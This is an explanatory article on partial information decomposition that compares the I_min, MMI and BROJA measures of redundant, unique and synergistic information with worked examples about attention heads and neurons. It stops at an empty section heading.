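# Partial information decomposition of redundant, unique and synergistic information between model components

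## Why mutual information cannot separate shared from joint information

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method from information theory that splits the information two or more source variables jointly provide about a target variable into three kinds. Redundant information is what each source provides on its own, unique information is what one source provides and the other does not, and synergistic information is available only from the sources together. Williams and Beer (2010) proposed the method for complex systems in general in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, list applications to brains, artificial neural networks, gene regulation and labour markets.

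In interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, the sources are parts of a network. For example, two attention heads may help a language model choose between "is", "are", "was" and "were". Both heads may carry the same information, that the subject is plural, or one may carry number and the other tense. The output may also depend on a combination that neither head reveals alone. If one head tracks whether a review contains "good" or "bad", and another tracks whether "not" comes before that word, the review's verdict can be determined only from both heads together. Anyone who wants to explain or prune the model needs to know which of these cases holds, and standard information theory often cannot distinguish them.

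A neuron is the smallest unit of a network. It adds up its inputs using learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result for a given input is the neuron's activation, a term that also covers the outputs of larger parts. A layer is a group of units at the same stage of the computation. Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and contain attention heads. At each token, a head assigns a weight to each token available to it, usually those up to that point, gathers information mainly from those with high weights, and adds the result to the model's running representation of the text. The model then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. Ablation means removing or replacing a component's activation, for instance with zero or with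 its average over many inputs, to see how the output changes.

A head's output is a long list of numbers, so researchers have to choose what to record. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes work on language models that records only the length of each head's output vector at each token. Any decomposition of such data therefore describes the lengths and omits any information carried by the vectors' directions.

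### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty, usually in bits. For a target T that takes the value t with probability p(t),

```
H(T) = sum over t of  p(t) · log2( 1 / p(t) )
```

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely words has 2. A coin that lands heads three times in four has only 0.811 bits, because its result is easier to guess. The conditional entropy H(T|S) is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, for someone who knows S. Mutual information is the difference between the two, and conditional mutual information is the same difference for an observer who already has another source:

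```
I(S1;T)    = H(T) − H(T|S1)
I(S1;T|S2) = H(T|S2) − H(T|S1,S2)
```

Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent. It is symmetric and measures only statistical dependence, so a head's activation can carry one bit of information about the output even if no later layer uses it.

*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) gives an example with three visual neurons and four equally likely images. Neurons 1 and 2 respond to the same place in the visual field, and neuron 3 responds to a neighbouring place. A 1 means the neuron fires.

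| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short bar, first place | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Short bar, second place | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Long bar over both places | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The image has 2 bits of entropy. Knowing whether neuron 1 fires leaves two possible images, so the neuron provides 1 bit. Neurons 2 and 3 also provide 1 bit each, yet all three together provide only 2 bits. The overlap is between neurons 1 and 2, which jointly provide 1 bit, so the conditional mutual information of neuron 2 given neuron 1 is zero. Neurons 1 and 3 jointly provide 2 bits, so neuron 3 adds a full bit to what neuron 1 provides.

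Comparing the sum of each component's mutual information with the target to their joint mutual information is enough to distinguish redundancy from synergy only when the two do not occur together.

### Four atoms, three equations

With two sources PID has four parts, or atoms: the redundancy Red, the unique information Unq1 and Unq2 of each source, and the synergy Syn. Three equations bind them to quantities that one can compute from the probabilities:

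```
I(S1;T)    = Red + Unq1
I(S2;T)    = Red + Unq2
I(S1,S2;T) = Red + Unq1 + Unq2 + Syn
```

Each ordinary measure therefore mixes different kinds of information. The mutual information between a single source and the target combines redundant and unique information. Conditioning on the other source removes the redundancy but adds the synergy, as subtracting the second line from the third shows: I(S1;T|S2) = Unq1 + Syn. This equation only rearranges the earlier ones, so there are still, as Riedl and Rosas put it, three equations and four unknowns.

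One further definition closes the gap. Most proposals supply a redundancy function, a formula that assigns a value to Red, and the rest follows by subtraction:

```
Unq1 = I(S1;T) − Red
Unq2 = I(S2;T) − Red
Syn  = I(S1,S2;T) − I(S1;T) − I(S2;T) + Red
```

If one definition assigns one more bit of redundancy than another to the same data, it must therefore assign one bit less to each unique term and one bit more to the synergy.

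In some systems the choice makes no difference, as long as no atom can be negative. For example, the target could be a fair coin flip and both sources copies of it.

| S1 | S2 | T | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

All three mutual informations equal 1 bit. The synergy is Red − 1 and each unique term is 1 − Red, so they are all non-negative only if Red is 1. The system therefore has 1 bit of redundancy and no unique or synergistic information.

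Now let the target copy the first source while the second is an unrelated coin.

| S1 | S2 | T | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

The first source, S1, provides 1 bit of information about the target, the second provides none, and the two together provide 1 bit. Because the second source has no information about the target, the redundancy is zero and the bit is unique to S1.

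The standard example of synergy is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The review with "not" and "bad" has this form.

| S1 | S2 | T | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The target is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of S1, and the same is true for S2. Each source alone therefore provides no information about the target, but together they provide 1 bit. Redundancy and unique information are zero, so the whole bit is synergy.

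The same reasoning limits Red in any system. If the atoms are non-negative, Red is at most the smaller of I(S1;T) and I(S2;T), and at least the larger of zero and I(S1;T) + I(S2;T) − I(S1,S2;T). These limits are often wide. *On extractable shared information* (2017) calls the bounds that follow from Williams and Beer's axioms crude. Some later definitions allow negative atoms, and these limits do not apply to them. The table adds two systems in which the limits allow a range of values for Red: an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if two independent fair bits are both 1, and the two-bit copy, whose target is the pair of two independent fair bits.

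| System | I(S1;T) | I(S2;T) | I(S1,S2;T) | Possible redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One irrelevant source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0 to 0.311 |
| Two-bit copy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 |

For the AND gate, the synergy can be anywhere from 0.189 to 0.5 bits. Griffith and Koch (2011), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, argued that two independent sources have nothing in common and hence no redundancy, which put the synergy at 0.189 bits. Griffith and Koch (2012), in a revised *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, reversed this position with a new measure under which independent sources can have positive redundancy, and the AND gate does, although its probabilities are the same in both versions.

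### What a zero can hide

One combination of the atoms needs no redundancy function. Add the information from the two single sources and subtract the joint information:

```
I(S1;T) + I(S2;T) − I(S1,S2;T)
   = (Red + Unq1) + (Red + Unq2) − (Red + Unq1 + Unq2 + Syn)
   = Red − Syn
```

This is the co-information. It is +1 for two identical bits, −1 for XOR and 0 when one source is irrelevant. Some papers use the opposite sign. Williams and Beer define interaction information as synergy minus redundancy, so a positive value in their paper corresponds to a negative value here. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) traces the idea to McGill's interaction information of 1954 and the name co-information to Bell in 2003.

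The co-information is a difference, so it shows only which of the two is larger. Griffith and Koch illustrate this with a system that combines duplication and XOR. Each source consists of a letter and a digit. The letter is the same in both sources, and the digits are independent. The target, in the third column below, consists of the shared letter and the XOR of the two digits. The fourth column shows a different target for the same sources, the two digits side by side. All eight rows are equally likely.

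| S1 | S2 | Letter and XOR | Both digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | a0 | a0 | 00 |
| a0 | a1 | a1 | 01 |
| a1 | a0 | a1 | 10 |
| a1 | a1 | a0 | 11 |
| b0 | b0 | b0 | 00 |
| b0 | b1 | b1 | 01 |
| b1 | b0 | b1 | 10 |
| b1 | b1 | b0 | 11 |

With the letter-and-XOR target, either source alone reveals the letter, which makes 1 bit of redundancy. Only the pair reveals the digit, which makes 1 bit of synergy. Each source has 1 bit of mutual information with the target and the pair has 2 bits, so the co-information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Griffith and Koch point out that every target value conveys one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, so the zero does not come from averaging over some values with redundancy and others with synergy.

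With both digits as the target, the letter is irrelevant and each source holds one digit that the other lacks. The natural reading is 1 bit unique to each source, with no redundancy or synergy. Yet the mutual informations are again 1, 1 and 2 bits, and the co-information is again zero. In both systems, each variable alone has 2 bits of entropy, every pair has 3, and all three variables together have 3. Any formula built only from these entropies therefore gives the same value for both systems. A definition must use the probabilities in some other way to distinguish them, and not every redundancy function succeeds. The one that Williams and Beer proposed assigns 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy to both systems.

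An analyst therefore cannot conclude from a near-zero co-information that two attention heads work independently. If the atoms are non-negative, a clearly positive value guarantees at least that much redundancy, and a negative value guarantees synergy of at least its magnitude. A positive value still leaves the amount of synergy unknown, and a negative value leaves the amount of redundancy unknown.

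With three sources, even the sign of the interaction information does not distinguish redundancy from synergy. Williams and Beer compare a system whose sources are three copies of one bit with a system whose target is the parity of three independent bits (whether the number of ones is odd). The interaction information is +1 bit for both, although the first system is purely redundant and the second purely synergistic.

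Co-information is the same whichever of the three variables is the target, but the atoms can change with that choice. Williams and Beer give an example in which the target has three equally likely values. The first source distinguishes one value from the other two, and the second source does the same for a different value. Their formula gives a third of a bit of synergy about the target. If the first source becomes the target instead, the synergy vanishes, because the original target alone determines the first source. A statement that two heads "are synergistic" is therefore incomplete unless it names the target.

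### From neurons in the cortex to the 2010 decomposition

The question about the two heads also arises for neurons, and neuroscientists studied it decades earlier. Gawne and Richmond (1993), in *How independent are the messages carried by adjacent inferior temporal cortical neurons?*, recorded from 28 pairs of neighbouring neurons in rhesus monkeys to see whether the cells duplicated information, carried it independently or encoded it jointly. The pairs carried on average 20% redundant information. Gawne and Richmond calculated that even this much overlap, if present in every pair, would limit a pool of neurons to at most five times the information carried by a single neuron. They found no evidence of synergy, but Williams and Beer list the paper's "synergy" as another name for interaction information. Interaction information is a net figure, so it cannot rule out synergy that is outweighed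 by a larger redundancy.

In *Symbols and synergy in a neural code*, Brenner, Strong and colleagues applied the same difference, the information from a pair of events minus the sum from the single events, to successive spikes of one motion-sensitive neuron in the fly. Two spikes a few milliseconds apart carried up to about 130% more information than they would have carried independently, while spikes at intermediate separations were mildly redundant, by 10 to 20%. Brenner and colleagues also rewrote the difference as the dependence between the two events when the stimulus is known, minus their dependence when it is not. This shows why "independent" is ambiguous here. *Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Population Codes* (Schneidman, Bialek and Berry, 2003) separates three senses of the word: the cells' activity may be independent overall, it may be independent once the stimulus is given,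 or the information from the cells may add up. In the third case the co-information is zero, which can hide equal amounts of redundancy and synergy.

Williams and Beer defined redundancy first and obtained the other atoms by subtraction. For each value of the target, they took the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about it, then averaged over the values. A lattice of source combinations extends the scheme to more than two sources. Their equations for two sources are now widely accepted, but their definition of redundancy is not. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010, with no general agreement on which is best.

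## Redundancy as the smaller amount of information

Williams and Beer's redundancy function, I_min, compares the sources one target value at a time, because mutual information is an average over those values. Two attention heads may each have half a bit of mutual information with the next word, yet one may be informative mainly when that word is "was" and the other mainly when it is "were". Comparing only the averages would miss this difference.

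### From surprise to I_min

The surprise of a target value t is log2(1/p(t)), so rare values have high surprise. For someone who learns that a source has the value s, the surprise becomes log2(1/p(t|s)). The specific information of the source about t is the average reduction in surprise, over the source values that occur when the target is t:

```
I(T=t;S) = sum over s of  p(s|t) · [ log2(1/p(t)) − log2(1/p(t|s)) ]
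```

A single term can be negative, because a source sometimes makes the true target value look less likely, but the sum is never negative. Its average over the target values is the ordinary mutual information I(S;T). Williams and Beer considered other ways of splitting mutual information by value and cited a proof that only this one is never negative.

I_min takes the smaller specific information at each target value and averages the results:

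```
Red = sum over t of  p(t) · min{ I(T=t;S1), I(T=t;S2) }
```

Williams and Beer's example with three equally likely target values shows the effect of taking the minimum. S1 reveals whether the target is 2, and S2 reveals whether it is 1.

| Target value | From S1 | From S2 | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 1.585 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Average | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.585 |

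Each source has 0.918 bits of mutual information with the target, but the sources are most informative about different target values. I_min assigns 0.585 bits to redundancy and leaves a third of a bit as unique information for each source.

In the AND gate with fair inputs, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, so an output of 1 has a surprise of 2 bits. When the output is 1, the first input must also be 1. Given that input, an output of 1 has probability 1/2 and a surprise of 1 bit. The first input's specific information about an output of 1 is the difference, 1 bit.

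An output of 0 has a surprise of only 0.415 bits. In two of the three equally likely cases behind it, the first input is 0, which makes the output certain and removes all the surprise. In the remaining case the first input is 1, which raises the surprise to 1 bit, an increase of 0.585. The average reduction is 2/3 · 0.415 − 1/3 · 0.585, or 0.082 bits. The second input gives the same two values, so the minimum changes nothing:

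```
Red  = 3/4 · 0.082 + 1/4 · 1 = 0.311
Unq1 = Unq2 = 0.311 − 0.311 = 0
Syn  = 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 + 0.311 = 0.5
```

### The two-bit copy

In the two-bit copy, the target has four equally likely values, 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with a surprise of 2 bits. Knowing either source narrows these to two and cuts the surprise to 1 bit. Each source therefore provides 1 bit of specific information about every target value, so I_min is 1 bit. This makes the two sources fully redundant even though they are independent. It leaves no unique information, and the synergy is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit.

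Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) objected in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* that I_min compares amounts of information and ignores their content. Suppose the target consists of two bits and each source gives one of them. If the target is 01, the first source leaves 00 and 01 as possibilities, while the second leaves 01 and 11. Both sources reduce surprise by the same amount, but they support different conclusions. Harder and colleagues also varied the correlation between the two bits. As the bits went from independent to identical, their mutual information rose from 0 to 1 bit, while I_min stayed at 1 bit.

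The problem can also arise when part of the target is irrelevant to the question. In another of their examples, a process Y copies the previous value of a process Z, while an unrelated process X repeats its own value. The target is the next state of X and Y together, and the sources are the current state of that pair and the current value of Z. X and Z act as the two independent coins, so I_min counts the bit that passes from Z to Y as synergy. Without X in the target, the same bit is unique to Z. Liardi and colleagues describe a practical counterpart in which the sources are the pasts of two time series, the target is their joint future, and each series depends strongly on its own past and hardly on the other.

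Liardi and colleagues also cite Bertschinger and colleagues' finding that I_min can fall when the target becomes more detailed. Suppose a coin decides which of two heads copies the correct bit while the other outputs noise. Each head then matches the correct bit three-quarters of the time and has 0.189 bits of mutual information with it, all of it redundant under I_min. If the target also records which head did the copying, then for each target value the head that copied has 1 bit of specific information and the other has none. The redundancy drops to zero, although the target still contains the correct bit.

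*Quantifying unique information* (2013) defines redundancy through an optimisation and proves that I_min is never smaller than this measure. The paper adds that examples in which I_min is "unreasonably large" are easy to find.

Harder and colleagues proposed a further requirement, the identity property. If the target is simply the pair of sources, the redundancy must equal the mutual information between them:

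```
Red = I(S1;S2)   whenever   T = (S1,S2)
```

For two independent bits this gives zero. For two fair bits that agree 80% of the time, it gives 0.278 bits (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026, *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*), while I_min still gives 1. Harder and colleagues constructed a measure with the identity property. Each value of a source implies a probability distribution over the target. Their measure counts information from one source only to the extent that mixtures of the other source's distributions can reproduce it. It does this in both directions and takes the smaller result.

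### Shared information between independent sources

The identity property applies only when the target copies the sources. For other targets, Harder and colleagues rejected Griffith and Koch's original position that independent sources cannot have redundancy. In an AND gate with independent inputs, a 0 at either input guarantees that the output is 0, so both observations change the output's probabilities in the same way. The measure from Harder and colleagues therefore agrees with I_min here, giving 0.311 bits of redundancy.

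Harder and colleagues call this mechanistic redundancy, because it comes from the mechanism that turns the sources into the target. Source redundancy already appears as mutual information between the sources. They do not rigorously define either term, and they note that the two are not always separable.

Their dice example shows how the mechanism affects redundancy. Two independent dice have faces numbered 0 to 5, and the target is α times the first die plus the second. With α = 6, every pair of rolls gives a different total, so the target is a copy of the pair and the redundancy is zero. With α = 1, many pairs give the same total, and a high roll of either die makes a high total more likely, so the redundancy is positive. It falls as α increases, although the dice do not change.

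This reply can also extend to the two-bit copy itself. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) discusses the requirement that a decomposition stay the same when values are relabeled, such as when 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 00, 01, 10 and 11. Under this requirement, a pair of bits is no different from a single variable with four values. If both sources are 0, the first rules out 10 and 11, and the second rules out 01 and 11. Both therefore rule out 11, which supports some redundancy but hardly a full bit, since each source also rules out a value that the other leaves open.

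The example is therefore strong evidence against I_min, but it does not establish the right value. Matthias and colleagues describe the identity property as controversial, and with three or more sources it conflicts with other properties that many researchers want. The right value for the AND gate is also unsettled. Van Santen and colleagues consider both 0 and 0.311 bits of redundancy defensible, because the mutual informations do not determine whether the two inputs carry the same content.

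### The minimum mutual information rule

Many applied studies use a simpler formula, the minimum mutual information rule (MMI):

```
Red = min{ I(S1;T), I(S2;T) }
```

I_min takes the minimum at each target value and then averages, whereas MMI averages first and then takes the minimum, so MMI is never smaller than I_min. The two are equal when the same source has the smaller specific information at every target value, or when the sources always tie, as in the AND gate and the two-bit copy. They differ in the example with three target values.

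| System | Rule | Redundancy | Unique, each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | I_min and MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two-bit copy | I_min and MMI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three target values | I_min | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Three target values | MMI | 0.918 | 0 | 0.667 |

MMI ignores that the sources in the last system are informative about different values, so it is worse than I_min by the standard of Harder and colleagues' objection. Its main theoretical support comes from *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (Barrett, 2014), which studies jointly Gaussian variables. These have bell-shaped distributions, and their correlations determine all the mutual informations among them. Barrett proved that a class of measures reduces to MMI if the sources and target are jointly Gaussian and the target is a single number. The sources may be vectors of any length.

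The class contains every non-negative decomposition in which the redundancy and unique information depend only on how each source separately relates to the target. It includes I_min, the measure of Harder and colleagues, and the measure in *Quantifying unique information*.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with single-number sources. Let the weaker source S1 have correlation a with the target, and let the stronger source S2 have correlation c. A measure in this class gives the same unique information whatever the correlation between the sources, so one may choose that correlation freely. If it is a/c, S1 behaves like a noisy copy of S2 and adds nothing for someone who already knows S2:

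```
I(S1;T|S2) = Unq1 + Syn = 0
```

Neither atom can be negative, so both are zero in this altered system. Unq1 is the same in the original system, so it is zero there too. Therefore Red = I(S1;T), which is the MMI rule. The synergy may differ between the two systems because it depends on the correlation between the sources.

Van Santen and colleagues show that in the Gaussian case the source with the weaker correlation has the smaller specific information at every value of the target. Taking the minimum before averaging, as I_min does, therefore gives the same result as taking it afterward.

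Barrett's proof does not extend to targets with more than one dimension, because the altered system it requires does not always exist. A single logit difference can meet this condition, but the joint next state of two components cannot. The theorem also excludes measures that use the correlation between the sources. If the sources have correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 with the target, MMI gives 0.126 bits of redundancy, while I_dep, a measure based on maximum-entropy models, gives only 0.043 bits over part of the range of correlations between the sources. Even for Gaussian data, the agreement between measures depends on Barrett's assumption that redundancy is unaffected by the correlation between the sources.

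### Two consequences of the rule

Let S1 again be the source with less information about the target. The equations for the atoms give

```
Red  = I(S1;T)
Unq1 = I(S1;T) − I(S1;T) = 0
Unq2 = I(S2;T) − I(S1;T)
Syn  = I(S1,S2;T) − I(S1;T) − I(S2;T) + I(S1;T)
     = I(S1,S2;T) − I(S2;T)
```

Under MMI, all the information the weaker source provides alone counts as redundant, so that source never has unique information. If the sources are equally informative, neither has any. Synergy is the joint information minus that of the stronger source, which is everything the weaker source adds once the stronger one is known. The added information counts as synergy even if it is a private bit that can be read from the weaker source alone.

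The redundancy also does not respond to the relation between the sources. Barrett's formulas give the following values, in bits, for two Gaussian sources that each have a correlation of 0.5 with the target:

| Correlation between the sources | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.208 | 1.085 |
| 0 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| 0.9 | 0.208 | 0.013 |

Two independent sources thus have exactly as much redundancy as two that are nearly identical. Only the synergy changes.

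### What MMI results cannot show

Van Santen and colleagues say MMI is widely used in neuroscience and physiology because it is simple and agrees with other measures in the Gaussian case. It needs only three mutual informations, which can be computed from the correlations when the data are Gaussian. Riedl and Rosas call MMI canonical for Gaussian variables. They say it may be unsuitable for more general data, but can still serve as an upper bound on redundancy there. The work on attention heads that they describe uses MMI.

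A positive redundancy under MMI shows that both sources have some information about the target, but not that they have the same information. The rule also cannot distinguish systems with equal mutual informations. For example, it assigns 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy to both the letter-and-XOR system and the one whose target is both digits.

MMI also cannot show that two components each hold information the other lacks, because it always assigns zero unique information to the one with less information about the target. This matters when researchers compare one variable with all the others merged into a single source. The merged source usually has more information about the target, and MMI then assigns the single variable zero unique information whatever the data. Van Santen and colleagues point to a preprint on symptom networks that used this design and reported zero or nearly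 zero unique information for every link. The same would happen to a neuron compared with the rest of its layer if the rest had at least as much information about the target.

Van Santen and colleagues prove that MMI gives the largest redundancy, the largest synergy and the smallest unique information of any non-negative decomposition with two sources. A high synergy under MMI therefore does not show that the target depends on an interaction between the sources.

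One study simulated binary targets whose log-odds were a weighted sum of two sources, with no interaction term. Minimum mutual information (MMI) assigned more than 1% of the joint information to synergy in 86% of these systems. In 46%, it yielded synergy even though the co-information indicated no net synergy. Across all the systems, another non-negative decomposition could have counted 68% of the synergy under MMI as unique information.

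MMI gives a more reliable result for the unique information of the stronger source, S2. It sets this to I(S2;T) − I(S1;T), the smallest value that any non-negative decomposition allows, so a positive difference means that S2 has unique information under all of them.

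## Unique information as an optimisation problem

MMI always gives the weaker source zero unique information, because it defines redundancy first and leaves unique information as a remainder. *Quantifying unique information*, by Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay, instead starts by defining unique information, based on what someone who sees only one source could do that someone who sees only the other could not. The other atoms then follow by subtraction. The measure is called BROJA, after their initials. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) applies it to successive steps of a model's written reasoning. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) uses a neural estimator to apply it to the image and text inputs of 26 models.

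### Re-pairing the sources

BROJA keeps each source's relation to the target and lets the relation between the sources vary. If P is the actual distribution, the set Δ_P contains every joint distribution Q that satisfies

```
Q(t,s1) = P(t,s1)   and   Q(t,s2) = P(t,s2)   for all t, s1, s2
```

Suppose a researcher has recorded the activations of two attention heads on many reviews, each labelled positive or negative. She can re-pair the first head's activations with the second's among reviews that share a label. Each re-pairing gives a member of Δ_P. Re-pairing can create or destroy correlation between the heads, but it never changes how either head relates to the label.

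The unique information of S1 is the least that S1 adds to S2 anywhere in this set:

```
Unq1 = minimum over Q in Δ_P of  I_Q(S1;T|S2)
```

Here I_Q is the mutual information computed from Q. The remaining atoms are

```
Red  = I(S1;T) − Unq1
Unq2 = I(S2;T) − Red
Syn  = I(S1,S2;T) − minimum over Q in Δ_P of  I_Q(S1,S2;T)
```

A single minimisation gives all four terms of the decomposition. I(S1;T) and I(S2;T) are the same for every distribution Q in Δ_P, and I_Q(S1;T|S2) equals the joint information I_Q(S1,S2;T) minus I(S2;T), so the same distributions minimise both I_Q(S1;T|S2) and the joint information. These distributions also maximise the co-information, and that maximum is the redundancy.

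Griffith and Koch arrived at the same minimisation starting from synergy. They describe synergy as the whole minus the union of its parts, rather than the usual sum, because a sum counts shared information twice. Their union information is the smallest joint information compatible with the two source–target relations.

In the XOR system, each source on its own is independent of the target, so Δ_P also contains the distribution in which all three variables are independent coin flips. Under that distribution, the sources jointly carry zero information about the target, so the synergy is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Another distribution in Δ_P reaches the same minimum, with the two sources as copies of one coin flip and the target as a separate flip. *Properties of Unique Information* (Rauh, Schünemann and Jost) identifies conditions under which several distributions reach the minimum. The atoms are the same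 whichever one a solver returns, but the correlation between the sources can differ, so that correlation is not a finding about the network.

BROJA's minimum over Δ_P rests on two assumptions. The first, the fixed-marginals assumption, is that unique information depends only on how each source separately relates to the target, so Unq1 is the same for every distribution Q in Δ_P. I_Q(S1;T|S2) equals Unq1 plus the synergy and varies with Q. Synergy cannot be negative, so the minimum of I_Q(S1;T|S2) is an upper bound on Unq1. The second assumption is that some distribution in Δ_P has no synergy, which makes Unq1 equal to this bound. Bertschinger and colleagues consider this natural because synergy lies in how all three variables vary together, so the two source–target relations alone should not be enough to deduce that it is present.

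BROJA provably gives the largest unique information, and the smallest redundancy and synergy, of any continuous non-negative measure that makes the fixed-marginals assumption. MMI makes the same assumption but gives the smallest unique information and the largest redundancy and synergy. Computing both therefore gives the full range of values that this class of measures allows for a given dataset. The minimisation for BROJA is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, although finding it can be slow or numerically unstable in practice. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) provides an algorithm for it.

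### Decisions and the Blackwell order

A decision problem consists of a set of actions and a reward that depends on the action and the target's value. Someone observes one source and takes the action with the highest expected reward. S1 has unique information relative to S2 if observing S1 gives a higher expected reward than observing S2 in at least one decision problem. Wibral and colleagues describe the idea by saying that if Alice's variable has unique information, she must be able to prove it.

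Nobody can check every decision problem, but a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953 makes this unnecessary. S2 serves at least as well as S1 in every decision problem exactly when one can imitate S1 by passing S2 through a channel. A channel λ is a random rule that turns each value of S2 into a value of S1 without access to the target:

```
P(s1|t) = sum over s2 of  P(s2|t) · λ(s1|s2)   for all t, s1
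```

If such a channel exists, S2 is at least as high as S1 in the Blackwell order, and BROJA gives S1 zero unique information. To show this, we can keep S2 from the data and replace S1 with the output of the channel applied to S2. The resulting distribution belongs to Δ_P because it preserves both source–target relations. The substitute adds no information about the target once S2 is known, so the minimum is zero. Bertschinger and colleagues also prove the converse, so Unq1 is zero exactly when S2 serves at least as well as S1 in every decision problem.

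Suppose the target is a fair coin, S1 matches it 80% of the time, and S2 matches it 90% of the time. Flipping S2 with probability 1/8 gives a variable that matches the target with probability 0.9 · 7/8 + 0.1 · 1/8 = 0.8, which reproduces S1's relation to the target. S1 therefore has no unique information, regardless of how its errors relate to those of S2.

If S1 instead reveals the coin on 40% of occasions and is blank on the rest, it has 0.4 bits of mutual information with the target, against 0.531 for S2. S2 is better for someone who has to guess, with 90% correct guesses against 70%. But S1 is better if a correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess loses 20 and abstaining earns 0. Guessing from S2 then has an expected reward of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so it is best to abstain, whereas guessing from S1 only when the coin is visible earns 0.4 on average. Since each source is better for one of these tasks,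 neither is above the other. In particular, no channel can turn S2, which is sometimes wrong, into a signal that is never wrong when it is not blank. Under BROJA, S1 has 0.079 bits of unique information, S2 has 0.210, and 0.321 bits are redundant. Under MMI, all 0.4 bits from S1 would count as redundant.

The channel condition depends only on the probabilities of the source values given the target, not on how common each target value is. If a researcher rebalances her reviews so that both labels are equally frequent, the sizes of the atoms may change, but a unique term that was zero stays zero. The same logic supports a theorem by Halder and colleagues that adding independent noise to a reasoning step cannot increase its unique information about the answer, because the noisy step is the original passed through a channel.

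Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that the decision argument determines when unique information is zero, but not how large it is otherwise. The measure that Harder and colleagues built from mixtures of distributions gives zero in exactly the same cases, but the two measures assign different amounts in the dice example when the dice are partly correlated and the multiplier is 2, 3 or 4. Bertschinger and colleagues had no argument for which behaviour is more intuitive. BROJA's values therefore rest on the further assumption that some distribution in Δ_P has no synergy.

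### The two-bit copy and the AND gate

In the two-bit copy, the target's value determines both sources. Every case with the target 01 has the same pair of source values, so re-pairing changes nothing and Δ_P contains only the actual distribution. The atoms follow directly:

```
Unq1 = I(S1;T|S2) = 1
Unq2 = I(S2;T|S1) = 1
Red  = 1 − 1 = 0
Syn  = 2 − 2 = 0
```

This is the result that critics of I_min wanted, and BROJA has the identity property for correlated bits too.

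Re-pairing is also impossible if the target determines just one of the sources, and the synergy is then zero. A researcher who chooses a detailed later state of the network as the target will therefore get zero synergy from BROJA if that state contains an exact copy of one head's output, however the network uses the two heads.

For the AND gate, both inputs must be 1 when the output is 1. When the output is 0, we can shift probability among the four input pairs without changing how often each input is 1. A single number α, between 0 and 1/4, specifies each possible distribution.

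| T | S1 | S2 | Actual | Any member of Δ_P | Minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 + α | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 − α | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 − α | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | α | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The derivative of the joint information with respect to α is log2(α / (1/4 + α)), which is negative for every positive α. The joint information therefore falls steadily, from 0.811 bits at α = 0 through 0.467 at α = 1/8 to 0.311 at α = 1/4. At that point the two inputs are always equal, so neither adds anything to the other:

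```
Unq1 = Unq2 = 0
Red  = 0.311 − 0 = 0.311
Syn  = 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5
```

I_min gives the same values. The channel condition shows without any calculation that the unique information is zero, because the two inputs have the same relation to the output and each can replace the other. Griffith and Koch had only been able to place the synergy between 0.270 and 0.5 bits.

I_min, MMI and BROJA agree on the AND gate and the letter-and-XOR target, but BROJA gives less redundancy than the other two on the remaining systems in the next table. Of the three, only BROJA distinguishes the letter-and-XOR target from the target that consists of both digits.

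| System | BROJA redundancy | BROJA unique, each source | BROJA synergy | I_min redundancy | MMI redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Two-bit copy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three target values | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.585 | 0.918 |
| Letter and XOR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both digits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Correlation that the data lack

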